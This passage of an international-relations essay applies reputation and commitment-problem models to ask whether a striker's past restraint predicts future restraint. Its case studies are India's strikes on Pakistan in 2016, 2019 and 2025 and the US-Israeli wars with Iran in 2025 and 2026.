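3. If every ambitious striker stops, the stop carries no information. The adversary's belief that the striker has limited aims stays at 50 percent.

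4. Now suppose the adversary relaxes only if it is at least 75 percent sure. At 50 percent it stays on guard, so an ambitious striker gains nothing by waiting and might as well go on at once. But if all ambitious strikers went on at once, a stop would prove limited aims, the adversary would relax, and waiting would pay again.

5. The behavior settles between these extremes. An ambitious striker stops one time in three, which brings the adversary's belief after a stop to exactly 75 percent. The adversary, now indifferent, relaxes one time in nine. That makes waiting worth 1 on average, the same as going on immediately.

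The adversary learns less from a stop if it already trusts the striker. If it had started out 80 percent sure that the striker's aims were limited, it would relax after any stop. Every ambitious striker would then stop and wait for the larger prize, so the adversary would learn nothing from a stop. Different stakes can reverse this result. If the striker stood to gain 5 in each round, waiting would be worth at most 4.5, so an ambitious striker would continue in the first round, and a stop would prove that the striker's aims were limited.

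The Bayesian example assumed a fixed probability that an ambitious striker stops. In Sobel's theory, the striker chooses whether to stop, and is more likely to do so when the prize still to come is larger. Restraint over something small is therefore weak evidence of restraint over something large, even if no outside constraint contributed to the earlier restraint.

Research on espionage and surprise uses similar reasoning. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should risk a double agent or a cracked code, and when it should save one for a more important event. He concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) apply models of reputation to how intelligence sources are handled and note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

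A hostile party may also go through this cycle more than once. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy with two thresholds. The sender reports honestly until trust reaches the upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below the lower one, and then starts again. If the thresholds were 0.4 and 0.7, a sender with trust of 0.55 could be in either phase, depending on which threshold trust had crossed last. An adversary facing such a striker could not predict its behavior from the level of trust alone, and would also need to know whether that trust was rising or had recently been abused.

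Sobel's logic applies to air strikes only if an ambitious striker can benefit from the adversary's trust. If the adversary can't disperse its missiles or harden its bunkers anyway, the striker gains little by lulling it and has less reason to pretend that its aims are limited. Waiting to exploit trust is also risky. Axelrod (2014) compares cyber weapons to a double agent whom the enemy may discover before the important moment arrives. An ambitious leader who may soon lose office has a similar reason not to wait, because a successor may be the one to exploit the trust. Early restraint is therefore better evidence of a leader's aims when that leader may soon lose office, though the adversary may then soon be dealing with a successor.

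Small tests are also more informative when the stakes rise slowly. In Hua and Watson's model, a manager chooses how much responsibility to give a worker who may eventually betray the manager's trust. A bad worker waits for the big project if the stakes rise quickly, but has little to gain by waiting if they rise slowly, and so betrays early, when the damage is small. Suppose a gain in the next round is worth 80 percent of the same gain now. Waiting one more round is then worthwhile only if the stakes grow by more than 25 percent, ignoring any benefit from cooperating in the meantime. Hua and Watson cite laboratory experiments in which starting small and building up gradually helped players cooperate. Myerson similarly recommends a series of small reciprocal rewards for countries trying to improve their relations.

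A country under attack can rarely set such a schedule, because the striker chooses the targets and a crisis can raise the stakes many times over in a week. The step from a militant camp to a major air base, or from an air base to the government itself, is much larger than 25 percent. An adversary that has seen the striker stop after hitting a camp therefore learns little about whether it would stop after hitting an air base.

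Goldfien and colleagues reach a related conclusion about resolve. A weakly resolved leader has a strong incentive to feign firmness only when the present stakes are low compared with those expected later. A leader whose own survival is in danger will mostly act on what they stand to gain or lose at that moment, so their conduct reveals more about their resolve. If the same is true of restraint, the most useful episode in a striker's record is the one in which it had the most to gain by continuing. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that past conduct counts most when the same kind of issue returns, which also favors looking for a past episode that closely matches the present one.

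### When keeping one's word pays

The fifth premise of the argument from past restraint allows for a striker that would like to continue but stops to protect its record. The theory of repeated games gives a condition for this. Let *g* be what the striker would gain by going on, and *v* what its record of restraint is worth to it in each later period, for example because other countries give in to its demands without a fight. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. The record is then worth *vd* next period, *vd*² in the period after that, and so on. These amounts add up to *vd*/(1 − *d*), and the striker does at least as well by keeping its word if

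*v* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

Hua and Watson derive an equivalent condition for the version of their game in which both players know each other's payoffs. In that version, a player who betrays gets one large gain but gives up a smaller gain in every period, including the current one.

The weight *d* combines patience with the chance that the relationship will continue. A government that discounts the next period by 5 percent, and sees a 95 percent chance of still being able to use its record, has a *d* of about 0.9. If that chance falls to 63 percent, perhaps because an election is approaching, *d* falls to about 0.6. The table sets *v* at 1.

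| Weight on the future (*d*) | Future value of the record | Keeps its word if *g* is 1? | If *g* is 5? | If *g* is 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With *g* at 5, the promise holds at a *d* of 0.9, where the record is worth 9, and fails at 0.6, where it is worth only 1.5. The dividing line is a *d* of about 0.83. The first row shows how a government could build a perfect record over small matters and abandon it the first time a larger one came up. Unlike the ambitious striker in Sobel's theory, this government need not have planned to do so. Its record was always worth 1.5 to it, and it had never before stood to gain more than that by breaking a promise.

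The condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Hua and Watson note that even when their version holds, the game has many equilibria (patterns of behavior in which no player would gain by changing only their own actions), with different levels of trust. If an adversary expects the worst and fires first, the striker has nothing to preserve by holding back.

The formula also assumes that a striker who breaks its word loses its record completely and forever. If *d* is 0.9 and others forgive the striker after three periods, the loss is about 2.4, which is too little to deter it from taking a gain of 5. To deter it, they would have to withhold trust for at least eight periods.

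The loss also depends on whether observers agree that the striker broke its promise. Myerson warns that others may suspect a state of making false claims about the conditions to justify doing what suits it. A promise not to bomb unless the adversary rebuilds is especially open to this suspicion. Myerson suggests relying on independent countries to judge, since they can criticize a state without being hostile to it. A state can also raise *v* in the formula by publicly tying one promise to its other commitments, so that breaking it would put them all in doubt.

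### The commitment problem

So far the main danger has been that the striker wants more than it admits. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2004, 2006) explained how war can occur even when both sides know exactly what the other wants. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst, 2010) summarizes their argument that a rising state will make more forceful demands later, so a state in relative decline may find it rational to attack first. The rising state would like to promise not to use its new strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

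A bombed country that is rebuilding is a rising state. Suppose it and the striker dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. Today, with the other side's defenses in ruins, the striker has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war. After the bombed country has rebuilt, the striker's chance will be 50 percent. The bombed country could then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and would reject any settlement that gave it less, so the striker could get at most 60 from a settlement.

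The striker therefore prefers to fight now, even though a war wastes 20 in total. If the bombed country agreed today to keep 25 and leave the striker 75, both would do better than by fighting, since war now offers the bombed country only 10. But both sides know today that the bombed country would want at least 40 after rebuilding. The striker still has a reason to strike again even if it wants nothing beyond the disputed 100 and everyone is certain of that.

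Whether the pause can hold depends on the size of the shift in power. If rebuilding reduced the striker's chance of winning only from 80 to 70 percent, the striker could still get up to 80 in a later settlement, and a peaceful arrangement worth more than 70 would be available. In this example, the pause cannot hold once the shift exceeds the combined cost of war, measured on the same scale.

Evidence of moderate aims doesn't help here, but Cebul and colleagues reply that a valuable enough reputation might. In the example, fighting now gives the striker at least 10 more than waiting. If its record is worth 1 in each period on the same scale and *d* is 0.9, the record's future value is 9, and the striker attacks. If the record is worth 2 in each period, its future value is 18, and the striker does better to wait if a later settlement would give it close to 60.

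A reputation for restraint can offset the commitment problem when the expected shift in power is moderate and the striker expects to make many more demands of countries that are watching. A superpower with disputes on several continents may meet these conditions. A regional power with one serious enemy probably does not, because it has few other disputes in which its reputation would help. A striker that expects the rebuilt adversary to threaten its existence probably does not meet them either, because it could not count on surviving to benefit from its reputation.

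The bombed country can also make the shift in power smaller. Fuerst argues that the standard account overrates the danger of power shifts because it treats the rising state as passive, even though that state has good reason to try to avoid being attacked. In his models, a gesture that is merely expensive has no effect, but the rising state can help by limiting its own military gains or making public promises that would be politically damaging to break. Both measures reduce the commitment problem itself rather than reveal what the state wants.

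Fuerst tests this on three cases. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany feared preventive action and worked to reassure France, partly through the Coal and Steel Community and later through membership in NATO and the Western European Union. France in turn accepted limited German rearmament. In the 1930s, Germany saw that France was unwilling to act and exploited this by remilitarizing the Rhineland and annexing the Sudetenland. In the third case, Egypt's leaders were unwilling for domestic reasons to reassure Israel, and Fuerst attributes Israel's 1956 attack largely to that. A government that has just been bombed is likely to face the same domestic pressure, and few voters or generals will want it to rearm slowly to reassure the enemy.

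Cebul and colleagues note that reputations also fade as past behavior becomes less informative, so a reputation for restraint may be unable to cure long-term insecurity, though it can still shape what governments expect in the near future. Rebuilding an air defense network or a weapons program can take years. As the work proceeds, the striker has more reason to attack again, and the adversary can infer less from the striker's earlier restraint about what it will do.

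## India's limited strikes on Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025

India has attacked targets in Pakistani-held territory three times since 2016 and stopped each time. Each operation followed an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. Pakistan's government denies any part in those attacks. Narendra Modi was prime minister throughout, so Pakistani officials did not have to wonder whether a new leader would behave differently.

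### From the Line of Control to Balakot

In September 2016 militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri. On September 29 India announced "surgical strikes" on militant launch pads across the Line of Control, the informal frontier that divides Kashmir. Lt Gen Ranbir Singh, the army's director general of military operations (DGMO), said that the operations had "since ceased" and that India had no plans to continue them (*Statement by Indian Army DGMO Lt Gen Ranbir Singh*, posted on Prime Minister Narendra Modi's website). He had already informed his Pakistani counterpart of the strikes.

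Pakistan denied the strikes and said there had only been firing across the Line of Control, which its troops had returned. Its military said the Indian action took place in four sectors on Pakistan's side of the line, according to The News Minute (2016). The Council on Foreign Relations noted that what had happened was not entirely clear. Pakistan's denial left it with no strike to avenge, and that round of fighting ended.

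On February 14, 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. On February 26, Indian aircraft bombed what India called the largest training camp of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammad, at Balakot, which is outside Kashmir in territory that India does not dispute. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2019) called the bombing a "non-military preemptive action" aimed specifically at the camp. But India did not promise to stop, as it had in 2016, and it demanded that Pakistan dismantle all such camps. India said that it had killed a very large number of militants. According to The Wire's *Indian Foreign Secretary Vijay Gokhale's Statement on Strike on Jaish Camp* (2019), Pakistan said that its jets had intercepted the planes and that the bombs, released early, had hurt nobody.

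The next day Pakistani aircraft entered Indian airspace and, by India's account, attacked military posts. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it returned on March 1. India did not strike again. India said on March 9 that the Balakot strike had "achieved the intended objective" (*Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation*, 2019).

### Four days in May 2025

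On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them Hindu tourists, at Pahalgam. The Resistance Front claimed the attack, then retracted its claim. According to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025), India considers the group a proxy of Lashkar-e-Taiba, an older Pakistan-based group. Pakistan called the attack a false flag operation and offered to join a neutral investigation, but India refused.

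On May 7, 2025, India struck nine sites by its own count and six by Pakistan's. The political scientist Christopher Clary places seven of the nine close to Indian-administered Kashmir (*Four Days in May*, Stimson Center, 2025). The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India had not struck that far into the province since the 1971 war. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said 40 civilians had died.

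India's Ministry of Defence, in *OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025), described the strikes as "focused, measured and non-escalatory in nature" and stressed that they had spared Pakistani military facilities. India also warned that it would respond to any attack on military targets in India. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on interviews with 30 experts and former officials from the two countries, reports India's account that it used the hotline between the two directors general of military operations to say it was willing to stop if Pakistan did not escalate. India was promising to use no more force if Pakistan did not retaliate.

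Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that day, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four. India says Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles on the night of May 7, but Pakistan denied making any such attack before the night of May 9. India hit Pakistani air defenses on May 8 and 9, and early on May 10 it struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the capital. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases, and each government says the other started this last exchange.

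The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations agreed to a ceasefire that took effect at 5 p.m. Indian time on May 10, 2025. India says Pakistan asked for it, while Pakistan says India offered it. Pakistan also gives American diplomacy much of the credit, but India plays down the American role.

Whether India kept its promise depends partly on what happened on the night of May 7. If Pakistan launched the drones, India's reply the next morning was consistent with its warning. If Pakistan did not, India resumed bombing within about a day of promising to stop. Clary thinks Pakistan probably did attack, since videos and debris show Indian air defenses firing that night. But because Pakistan publicly denied it, Pakistanis saw India's reply as fresh aggression and a broken promise, while Indians believed their country had kept its word.

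### Two readings of the same record

One reading of this record is that India uses limited force and then stops. In all three cases, it first struck sites it linked to militants and did not try to hold territory, and the fighting ended within days. In 2019, it stopped even though Pakistan had hit back.

The other reading is that each round goes further than the last. South Asian Voices (2025) describes an escalation from raids across the Line of Control in 2016, to an air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, to a much wider campaign in 2025. McClafferty calls India's responses since 2016 an "ever-escalating pattern." The two readings lead to different forecasts for the next crisis.

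| What Pakistan has to predict | If India stops as before | If each round goes further |
|---|---|---|
| India's first targets | Militant camps | Deeper or more valuable sites, perhaps military ones |
| What follows if Pakistan holds its fire | India ends the operation | India ends it, then begins the next one at a higher level |
| What follows if Pakistan retaliates | A short exchange and a ceasefire | A longer exchange over more important targets |

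Pakistan could accept both, because the first describes how India's operations end and the second how large they become. It might then retaliate even if it fully believed that India had finished. Suppose an Indian strike does 10 units of damage to Pakistan, and the next will do 20 if Pakistan lets this one pass. Retaliating would bring 5 more units of damage now but limit the next strike to 12. Pakistan would suffer 30 units in total by waiting and 27 by retaliating. In this invented example, retaliation is worthwhile whenever it reduces the damage from the next strike by more than it adds now, and India's promise to stop this time does not affect the comparison.

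The growth in India's strikes has several possible causes. Clary notes that both sides used weapons in 2025 that neither had owned in 2019. The victims at Pahalgam were also civilians, whereas those at Uri and Pulwama belonged to the security forces. Or India may have meant to exceed its earlier strikes. General Anil Chauhan, its chief of defense staff at the time, told Deshpande (2026, *The political resolve was to do something big and teach Pakistan*) that this was the government's aim. Pakistani retaliation helps to explain why India moved on to air bases, but not why its opening strike was larger than in 2019. Three rounds are too few to separate these causes. India will go further in the next round if it wants to exceed its previous strikes each time, but it may not if it struck harder in 2025 because civilians had been massacred.

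### What Pakistan relied on in 2025

Before the 2025 strikes, Pakistani authorities reduced the number of people at places India might hit, and religious schools in Pakistani-held Kashmir closed. The authorities seem to have expected India to choose the same kind of target as before. If so, India's record helped them predict where it would begin. They also put the armed forces on high alert and gave the post of national security adviser to the chief of Inter-Services Intelligence, Pakistan's main spy agency. The appointment was meant to revive a dormant channel to his Indian counterpart, but Pakistan's military later said the two had held no direct talks.

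There is much less evidence that Pakistani leaders relied on India to stop. Clary argues that the fighting could have ended on May 7, 2025, after India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft. Pakistani leaders apparently decided that this was not enough to restore deterrence. Their decision doesn't prove that they disbelieved India's offer, because Pakistan's stated policy is to deny India any room for conventional strikes below the nuclear threshold. That gave Pakistan a reason to hit back even if India had finished its strikes.

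Pakistani officials' statements about the later strikes are more revealing. On May 9 Defense Minister Khawaja Asif said that India's drones were meant to find Pakistani weapons systems, according to Arab News' *Pakistan says India sending drones to detect location of weapons system* (2025). An attacker would want that information if it planned to do more. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar said that the attack on Nur Khan, so near the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate," according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. According to one Indian journalist, Pakistan's military raised fears on May 10 of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. All these statements concern what India was doing or could do next. Clary's chronology for the Stimson Center includes no Pakistani official who cited the fact that India stopped in 2016 or 2019 as a reason to expect it to stop again.

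Pakistan also relied on its nuclear weapons and on the United States. On the morning of May 10, its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal, but within hours Asif denied that any meeting was scheduled. Around the same time, Secretary of State Marco Rubio appears to have got Pakistan's army chief, or Dar, to agree to pursue a ceasefire. According to Egypt Independent (2025), an official involved in the diplomacy said that Pakistan had received "assurances" from Washington that India would abide by the ceasefire. Pakistan would have had less need of these assurances if it had trusted India's record.

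This evidence fits current-calculus theory fairly well, though it consists mostly of public statements. Officials who had told their people that India was an unprovoked aggressor would have found it hard to say publicly that they trusted it to stop. They may also have taken India's earlier conduct for granted and so not mentioned it. An earlier study by McClafferty's institute, BASIC, found that both governments had emerged from past crises confident that neither would force the other to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. Past crises may have strengthened that confidence, but BASIC attributes it mainly to a shared fear of nuclear war. Each side could therefore expect restraint from the other without believing that the other's aims were modest.

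### India's policy since the ceasefire

In 2016 India said that its operation had ceased. On May 12, 2025, Modi said that India had only suspended Operation Sindoor, its 2025 campaign, and that the campaign's future depended on Pakistan's behavior. He promised to answer any terrorist attack, to reject "nuclear blackmail" and to make no distinction between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Crisis Group suggests that he was partly trying to placate supporters who thought India had stopped while it was winning. Describing the stop as a pause made it less valuable as a precedent for restraint.

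The third of Modi's commitments matters most for a promise of limited aims. On May 7 India could point to the military sites it had spared as evidence that its aims were narrow. If it now treats Pakistan's government and the militants as one enemy, it could bomb an army headquarters and still say it had hit only terrorists and their sponsors. Pakistan has answered with its own doctrine, which Dar calls "quid pro quo plus," and its military spokesman has threatened to strike deeper into India.

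Indian commanders have kept to Modi's position in 2026. In a letter dated July 6, the new army chief, General Dhiraj Seth, told officers to prepare for "Operation Sindoor 2.0," according to *Op Sindoor 2.0 and Op Snow Leopard 2.0* (2026). Chauhan, who retired in May, still says the operation is paused, not over. On August 7 Pakistan signed a defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Türkiye under which each will treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Pioneer's *Pakistan will remain major security concern* (2026) reports Chauhan's warning that the pact might make Pakistan overconfident. It may equally make India more cautious. Either way, the next crisis will differ from the last in a way that India's record can't help Pakistan assess.

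### The five premises and the nuclear limit

India's record best supports the third of the five premises in the argument from past restraint, that the same decision-maker is in charge. It partly supports the first, that India stopped by choice. By the morning of May 10, 2025, India had shown that it could get through Pakistan's air defenses, and stopping disappointed many of Modi's supporters. But India had also lost aircraft three days earlier, and the United States was pressing both sides to stop.

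The fourth premise, that the new case resembles the old one, holds for the opponent and the kind of provocation but not for the weapons or the scale. The second premise has little support, because Pakistan saw the strikes of May 7 as escalatory whatever India intended, and its officials showed no sign that they had learned to trust India. There is also little sign of the fifth, that India values a record of stopping, because its leaders have worked since May 2025 to be known for striking back.

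Nuclear weapons make the first premise especially hard to judge. Even an India that wanted to cripple Pakistan's armed forces would have had reason to stop after a few days, because continuing might have provoked a nuclear response. If such an India would stop 90 percent of the time and an India with limited aims would stop 95 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, three stops should raise a neutral observer's belief in limited aims only from 50 to 54 percent. Pakistan's own arsenal still gives it reason to expect India to stop short of all-out war.

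A country without nuclear weapons lacks the protection Pakistan has against an attacker that decides to continue, so it can't infer from India's record that its own attacker will stop. But if its attacker does stop despite having little to fear from continuing, that is better evidence of limited aims than India's decision to stop in 2016, 2019 or 2025.

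## What the 2025 strikes on Iran were worth as a record in 2026

Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed it in June 2025, so the American decision to stop should have been better evidence of limited aims than any of India's decisions to stop. Eight months later, with Donald Trump still president, the United States and Israel began a much wider war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

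### The stop in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet for a sixth round of nuclear talks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, the United States joined on June 21, striking nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with the stated aim of eliminating the nuclear threat from Iran. The Trump administration said it had "obliterated" the sites. Iran fired missiles at the American-run air base at Al Udeid, in Qatar, on June 23, and Trump announced a ceasefire later that day.

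The United States had threatened a devastating response to any retaliation. In an essay dated five days before the second war, Safaei (2026) recalls that Trump instead treated Iran's missiles as an opening to "peace and harmony." American forces could have continued, and Iran could have done little to prevent it, so stopping looks like a choice.

But the United States had not promised Iran that it would refrain from further strikes. A week after the ceasefire, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, said that Washington must rule out further strikes before talks could resume, and that it had not stated its position on this "very important question," according to The Irish Times' *Tehran says US must rule out any further strikes on Iran* (2025). Stopping in June therefore added nothing to the record of kept assurances that Schelling asked for.

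The strikes also left much of the nuclear problem in place. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Iran could resume enriching uranium within months. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, probably survived, though Iran could not get at it. An attacker would have stopped at that point whether it was content with a delay or intended to strike again.

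### What each theory predicted

If leaders judge threats by power and interests, as in Press's current-calculus theory, then by February 2026 Iran's leaders should have expected a large attack and ignored the halt to the strikes in June 2025. Israel had hit Iran's air defenses in 2024, Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad had fallen, and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah was much weaker. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said Iran was weaker than it had ever been. The United States had carried out its largest military buildup in the Middle East since 2003, and it still wanted Iran to end all uranium enrichment, which Iran refused to do.

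Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest a different forecast, because the June stop was recent and involved the same opponent and the same kind of issue. Iranian leaders who treated it as a sign of restraint should have expected another short strike on nuclear sites. But they also had to consider the January 3, 2026 raid on Venezuela, in which US forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Although that raid involved a different country and dispute, it set a precedent for targeting a head of state.

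Another reading is that the attackers only paused in June, until it suited them to resume. The table compares the three readings.

| How Iranian leaders might have read June 2025 | What they should then have expected | Sensible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| As irrelevant, since power and interests decide | A large attack once American forces were in place | Concede, or get ready for a major war |
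| As a sign of American restraint | Another short strike on nuclear sites | Absorb it and retaliate lightly |
| As a pause | More attacks, whatever Iran did | Rearm and make the next round costly |

Fear of a large attack in February 2026 would fit both the current-calculus theory and the pause, so statements from the summer of 2025, before the American buildup, are more useful for telling the two explanations apart.

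### What Iranian leaders expected

In August 2025 Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said the country had to be ready for confrontation at any moment because it was in "a cessation of hostilities" and not a ceasefire. Yahya Rahim Safavi, a military adviser to Khamenei, called the situation a "war phase" and pointed out that Iran had no agreement with either Israel or the United States, according to Dawn's *Iran warns war with Israel could resume at any time* (2025). Both men described a pause, which counts only modestly against current-calculus theory because Iran was already weak in August.

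Not everyone in Tehran thought another attack was certain. Ali Larijani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, was reportedly urging colleagues that same month to lower uranium enrichment from 60 to 20 percent, partly to avoid further American and Israeli strikes. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group in Washington, took this from a British newspaper's interview with a senior Iranian official. Larijani would have had less reason to propose this if he expected the bombing to resume regardless. He seems to have believed that the attackers would hold back on certain conditions, and that Iran could still meet them. Members of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, opposed him.

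Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi (2025), wrote in the *Guardian* article *Peace Through Genuine Strength Can only Mean Diplomacy* that the June war ended because Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, begged Trump to rescue him from a quagmire after Iranian missiles had reached Israelis everywhere. He gave the United States no credit for restraint. Mercer's theory predicts this, since Araghchi attributed a welcome halt to the enemy's circumstances. But a foreign minister writing for foreign readers would say the same thing whatever he believed.

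Iranian statements became more threatening after the new year. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said that Iran might act on "any objective signs of a threat" without waiting to be hit (JURIST, *Iran warns US against military action in aftermath of Venezuela operation*, 2026). A senior official told Reuters on January 23 that Iran would treat any attack as all-out war, "limited, unlimited, surgical, kinetic, whatever they call it" (Nichols, *Iran will treat any attack as 'all-out war against us'*, 2026). On February 1 Khamenei said that the Americans wanted to "seize this country" and that a new war would be regional (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

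In mid-February Trump said he was considering a limited strike if Iran did not make a deal. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, replied, "I think there is no limited strike," according to Dawn's *Iran says any US attack including limited strikes* (2026).

These threats are poor evidence of what Iranian officials privately expected, because they were meant to deter. A president who believed that a small strike would start a large war could no longer treat it as a low-risk option. The threats do suggest that the officials thought a limited strike was possible, since there would otherwise have been little point in warning against one.

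We learn more from how Iran's leaders prepared. Kataeb's *Iran Braces for Conflict, Sets Military and Political Contingency Plans* cites a February *New York Times* report, based on six senior Iranian officials, that the government assumed American strikes were "inevitable and imminent" even while negotiations continued. Khamenei had put Larijani, who had argued for concessions six months earlier, in charge of preparing for war. Euronews' *Larijani takes over Iran's preparations for war, says report* (2026) adds that Iran had moved missile launchers toward its western border and the Persian Gulf coast. According to Annahar's *Iran’s supreme leader’s inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios*, Khamenei had also ordered four levels of successors for each post he filled himself.

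Iran would hardly have needed four replacements for every senior commander if it expected only a repeat of June's strikes on three nuclear sites. The officials who spoke to the newspaper may have wanted to show that Iran was ready, and a prudent government plans for disasters it thinks unlikely. Even so, by February Iran's leaders were taking seriously the possibility of a war aimed at them personally.

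Safaei gives the fullest account of how the two expectations could fit together. In his view, the June war convinced Iran's commanders that they were in "a recurring cycle of limited Israeli and American wars." They also concluded that Trump was willing to strike but did not want a long and costly fight, much as Saddam Hussein had concluded about the Americans after 1991. On Safaei's account, they thought they could break the cycle by making the next war longer and wider than Trump would tolerate. Safaei wrote this before that next war began, so he was not explaining it in hindsight, but he names no general who reasoned this way.

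An invented example shows why such a commander might escalate even if certain that every American strike would be limited. Suppose each limited round does Iran 10 units of damage, the rounds recur indefinitely, and Iran gives each future round 80 percent of the weight of the one before. The total damage is then 50, of which 40 comes from future rounds. A wide war does 30 units of damage now. If it has an even chance of ending the cycle, its expected damage is 30 plus half of 40, which is also 50. If the chance is better than even, the wide war does less expected damage than the limited rounds. As with Pakistan, a promise to stop this time does not affect the calculation.

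The American decision to stop striking Iran in June 2025 may have persuaded some Iranians that the next strike would be short, and so made them more willing to widen the war. No known statement or action by Iranian leaders before February 28, 2026, suggests that any of them counted on that restraint to keep them safe.

### February 28 and its other causes

American and Israeli forces attacked on February 28, two days after a third round of talks in Geneva. Trump said the goals were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and end its support for allied militias. He also urged Iranians to "seize control of your destiny." Anyone who used the June 2025 strikes to predict a brief attack on nuclear sites was badly wrong. Much had changed since June, however, so this does not prove that the earlier restraint was false.

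Protests over Iran's economy began in December 2025 and grew into the most serious challenge to the government in years. Security forces killed thousands of people while putting them down, and the violence peaked on January 8 and 9 (Walden, 2026, *Iran would react 'ferociously' to any US attack, warns of regional conflict*). Trump promised the protesters help and then held off. The uprising gave him a new grievance and made the government look ready to fall. Even if he had honestly wanted only to strike the three nuclear sites in June, he could have come to want more in January, much as happened with Libya in 2011. But he had already signaled openness to regime change during the June war, so the uprising may have changed his opportunity more than his aims.

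The failure of the talks is harder to interpret. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said that a deal was "within our reach," while American officials said that Iran was not serious. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* quotes two former State Department officials who disagree about whether the talks were sincere. Brett Bruen thought they looked like a ruse. Nate Swanson, who worked on the Iran negotiations in 2025, thought the talks were genuine but never close to success, because the Iranians expected something like the 2015 nuclear deal and Trump wanted the opposite. If Swanson is right, Trump carried out a threat against a government that had refused his terms, and the attack is little evidence of how he would have treated one that accepted them. If Bruen is right, Trump might have attacked Iran even if it had accepted.

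By the end of 2025, Trump had extended his warnings against rebuilding from Iran's nuclear sites to its missiles. In December he said that if Iran was building up its nuclear sites again, "we're going to have to knock them down," according to DW. The same day, he said the United States would support Israeli strikes if Iran continued with its missiles, the Arms Control Association reported. Davenport found no sign in satellite images that Iran had restarted its most sensitive nuclear work since June, although it had cleaned up bombed sites and continued work at others. It was, however, rebuilding and expanding its missile forces.

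Swanson adds that Khamenei became more obstinate after the June strikes and gave his negotiators less room to negotiate. The strikes may therefore have contributed to the second war by hardening Iran's position, whatever its leaders learned from them about American restraint.

Israel had its own aims, which made it the kind of partner Pauly warns about. Within days of the ceasefire, Defense Minister Israel Katz ordered an "enforcement plan" against Iran and called the June campaign "just the preview of a new Israeli policy," according to The War Zone's *Israel Vows To Maintain Air Superiority Over Iran*. The Irish Times' *Israel aims to maintain ‘aerial superiority’ over Iran* (2025) compared the plan with Israel's practice in Lebanon, where its aircraft had kept up near-daily strikes after a formal ceasefire in November 2024. Israel's conduct in Lebanon was a better guide to what Iran could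 expect than US conduct in June.

Israel's role does not explain the whole change, though. Israel began the June war without the United States, but in February the two attacked almost simultaneously, according to the analyst Marcus Schneider, quoted in DW's *Why did diplomacy fail between the US and Iran?* (2026). By then Netanyahu's demand that Iran give up enrichment and limit its missiles was close to the American position.

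Trump ordered both the 2025 and 2026 operations, so a change of leader cannot explain why they differed. By the reasoning of Renshon and colleagues, his stopping in June 2025 should have been an unusually good guide to what he would do next. It may have been a fair guide to how long he wanted to fight. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a hawkish Washington think tank, said that Trump likes his military confrontations "short, sharp, and decisive." That description fits the June 2025 strikes and the raid on Venezuela, and Trump at first said that the 2026 war would last about a month. His record was a much poorer guide to what he would hit. A target has to predict both, because even a short war can kill its head of state, as the five-week war in 2026 did.

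### Iran's restraint and how Washington read it

Iran had also held back in June 2025, when its only retaliation against the United States was the attack on Al Udeid. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (July 2026) argues that this response, like Iran's measured missile attacks on Israel in 2024, was meant to show resolve without starting an uncontrollable war, and that some people mistook it for weakness. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* goes further, arguing that the muted response and the success in Venezuela made the White House more confident before the February attack. Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, say only that Trump may have expected a reaction as mild as the one in June 2025, or the one in 2020 after he had the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani killed.

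None of the three includes a quote from an American official calling Iran weak because of what it did in June. The closest to direct evidence is a remark by Trump's negotiator, Steve Witkoff, who said a week before the war that Trump was wondering why Iran had not "capitulated" in the face of so much American force. Trump evidently expected Iran to give way, but the fleet offshore could have been reason enough to expect that, even without the June record.

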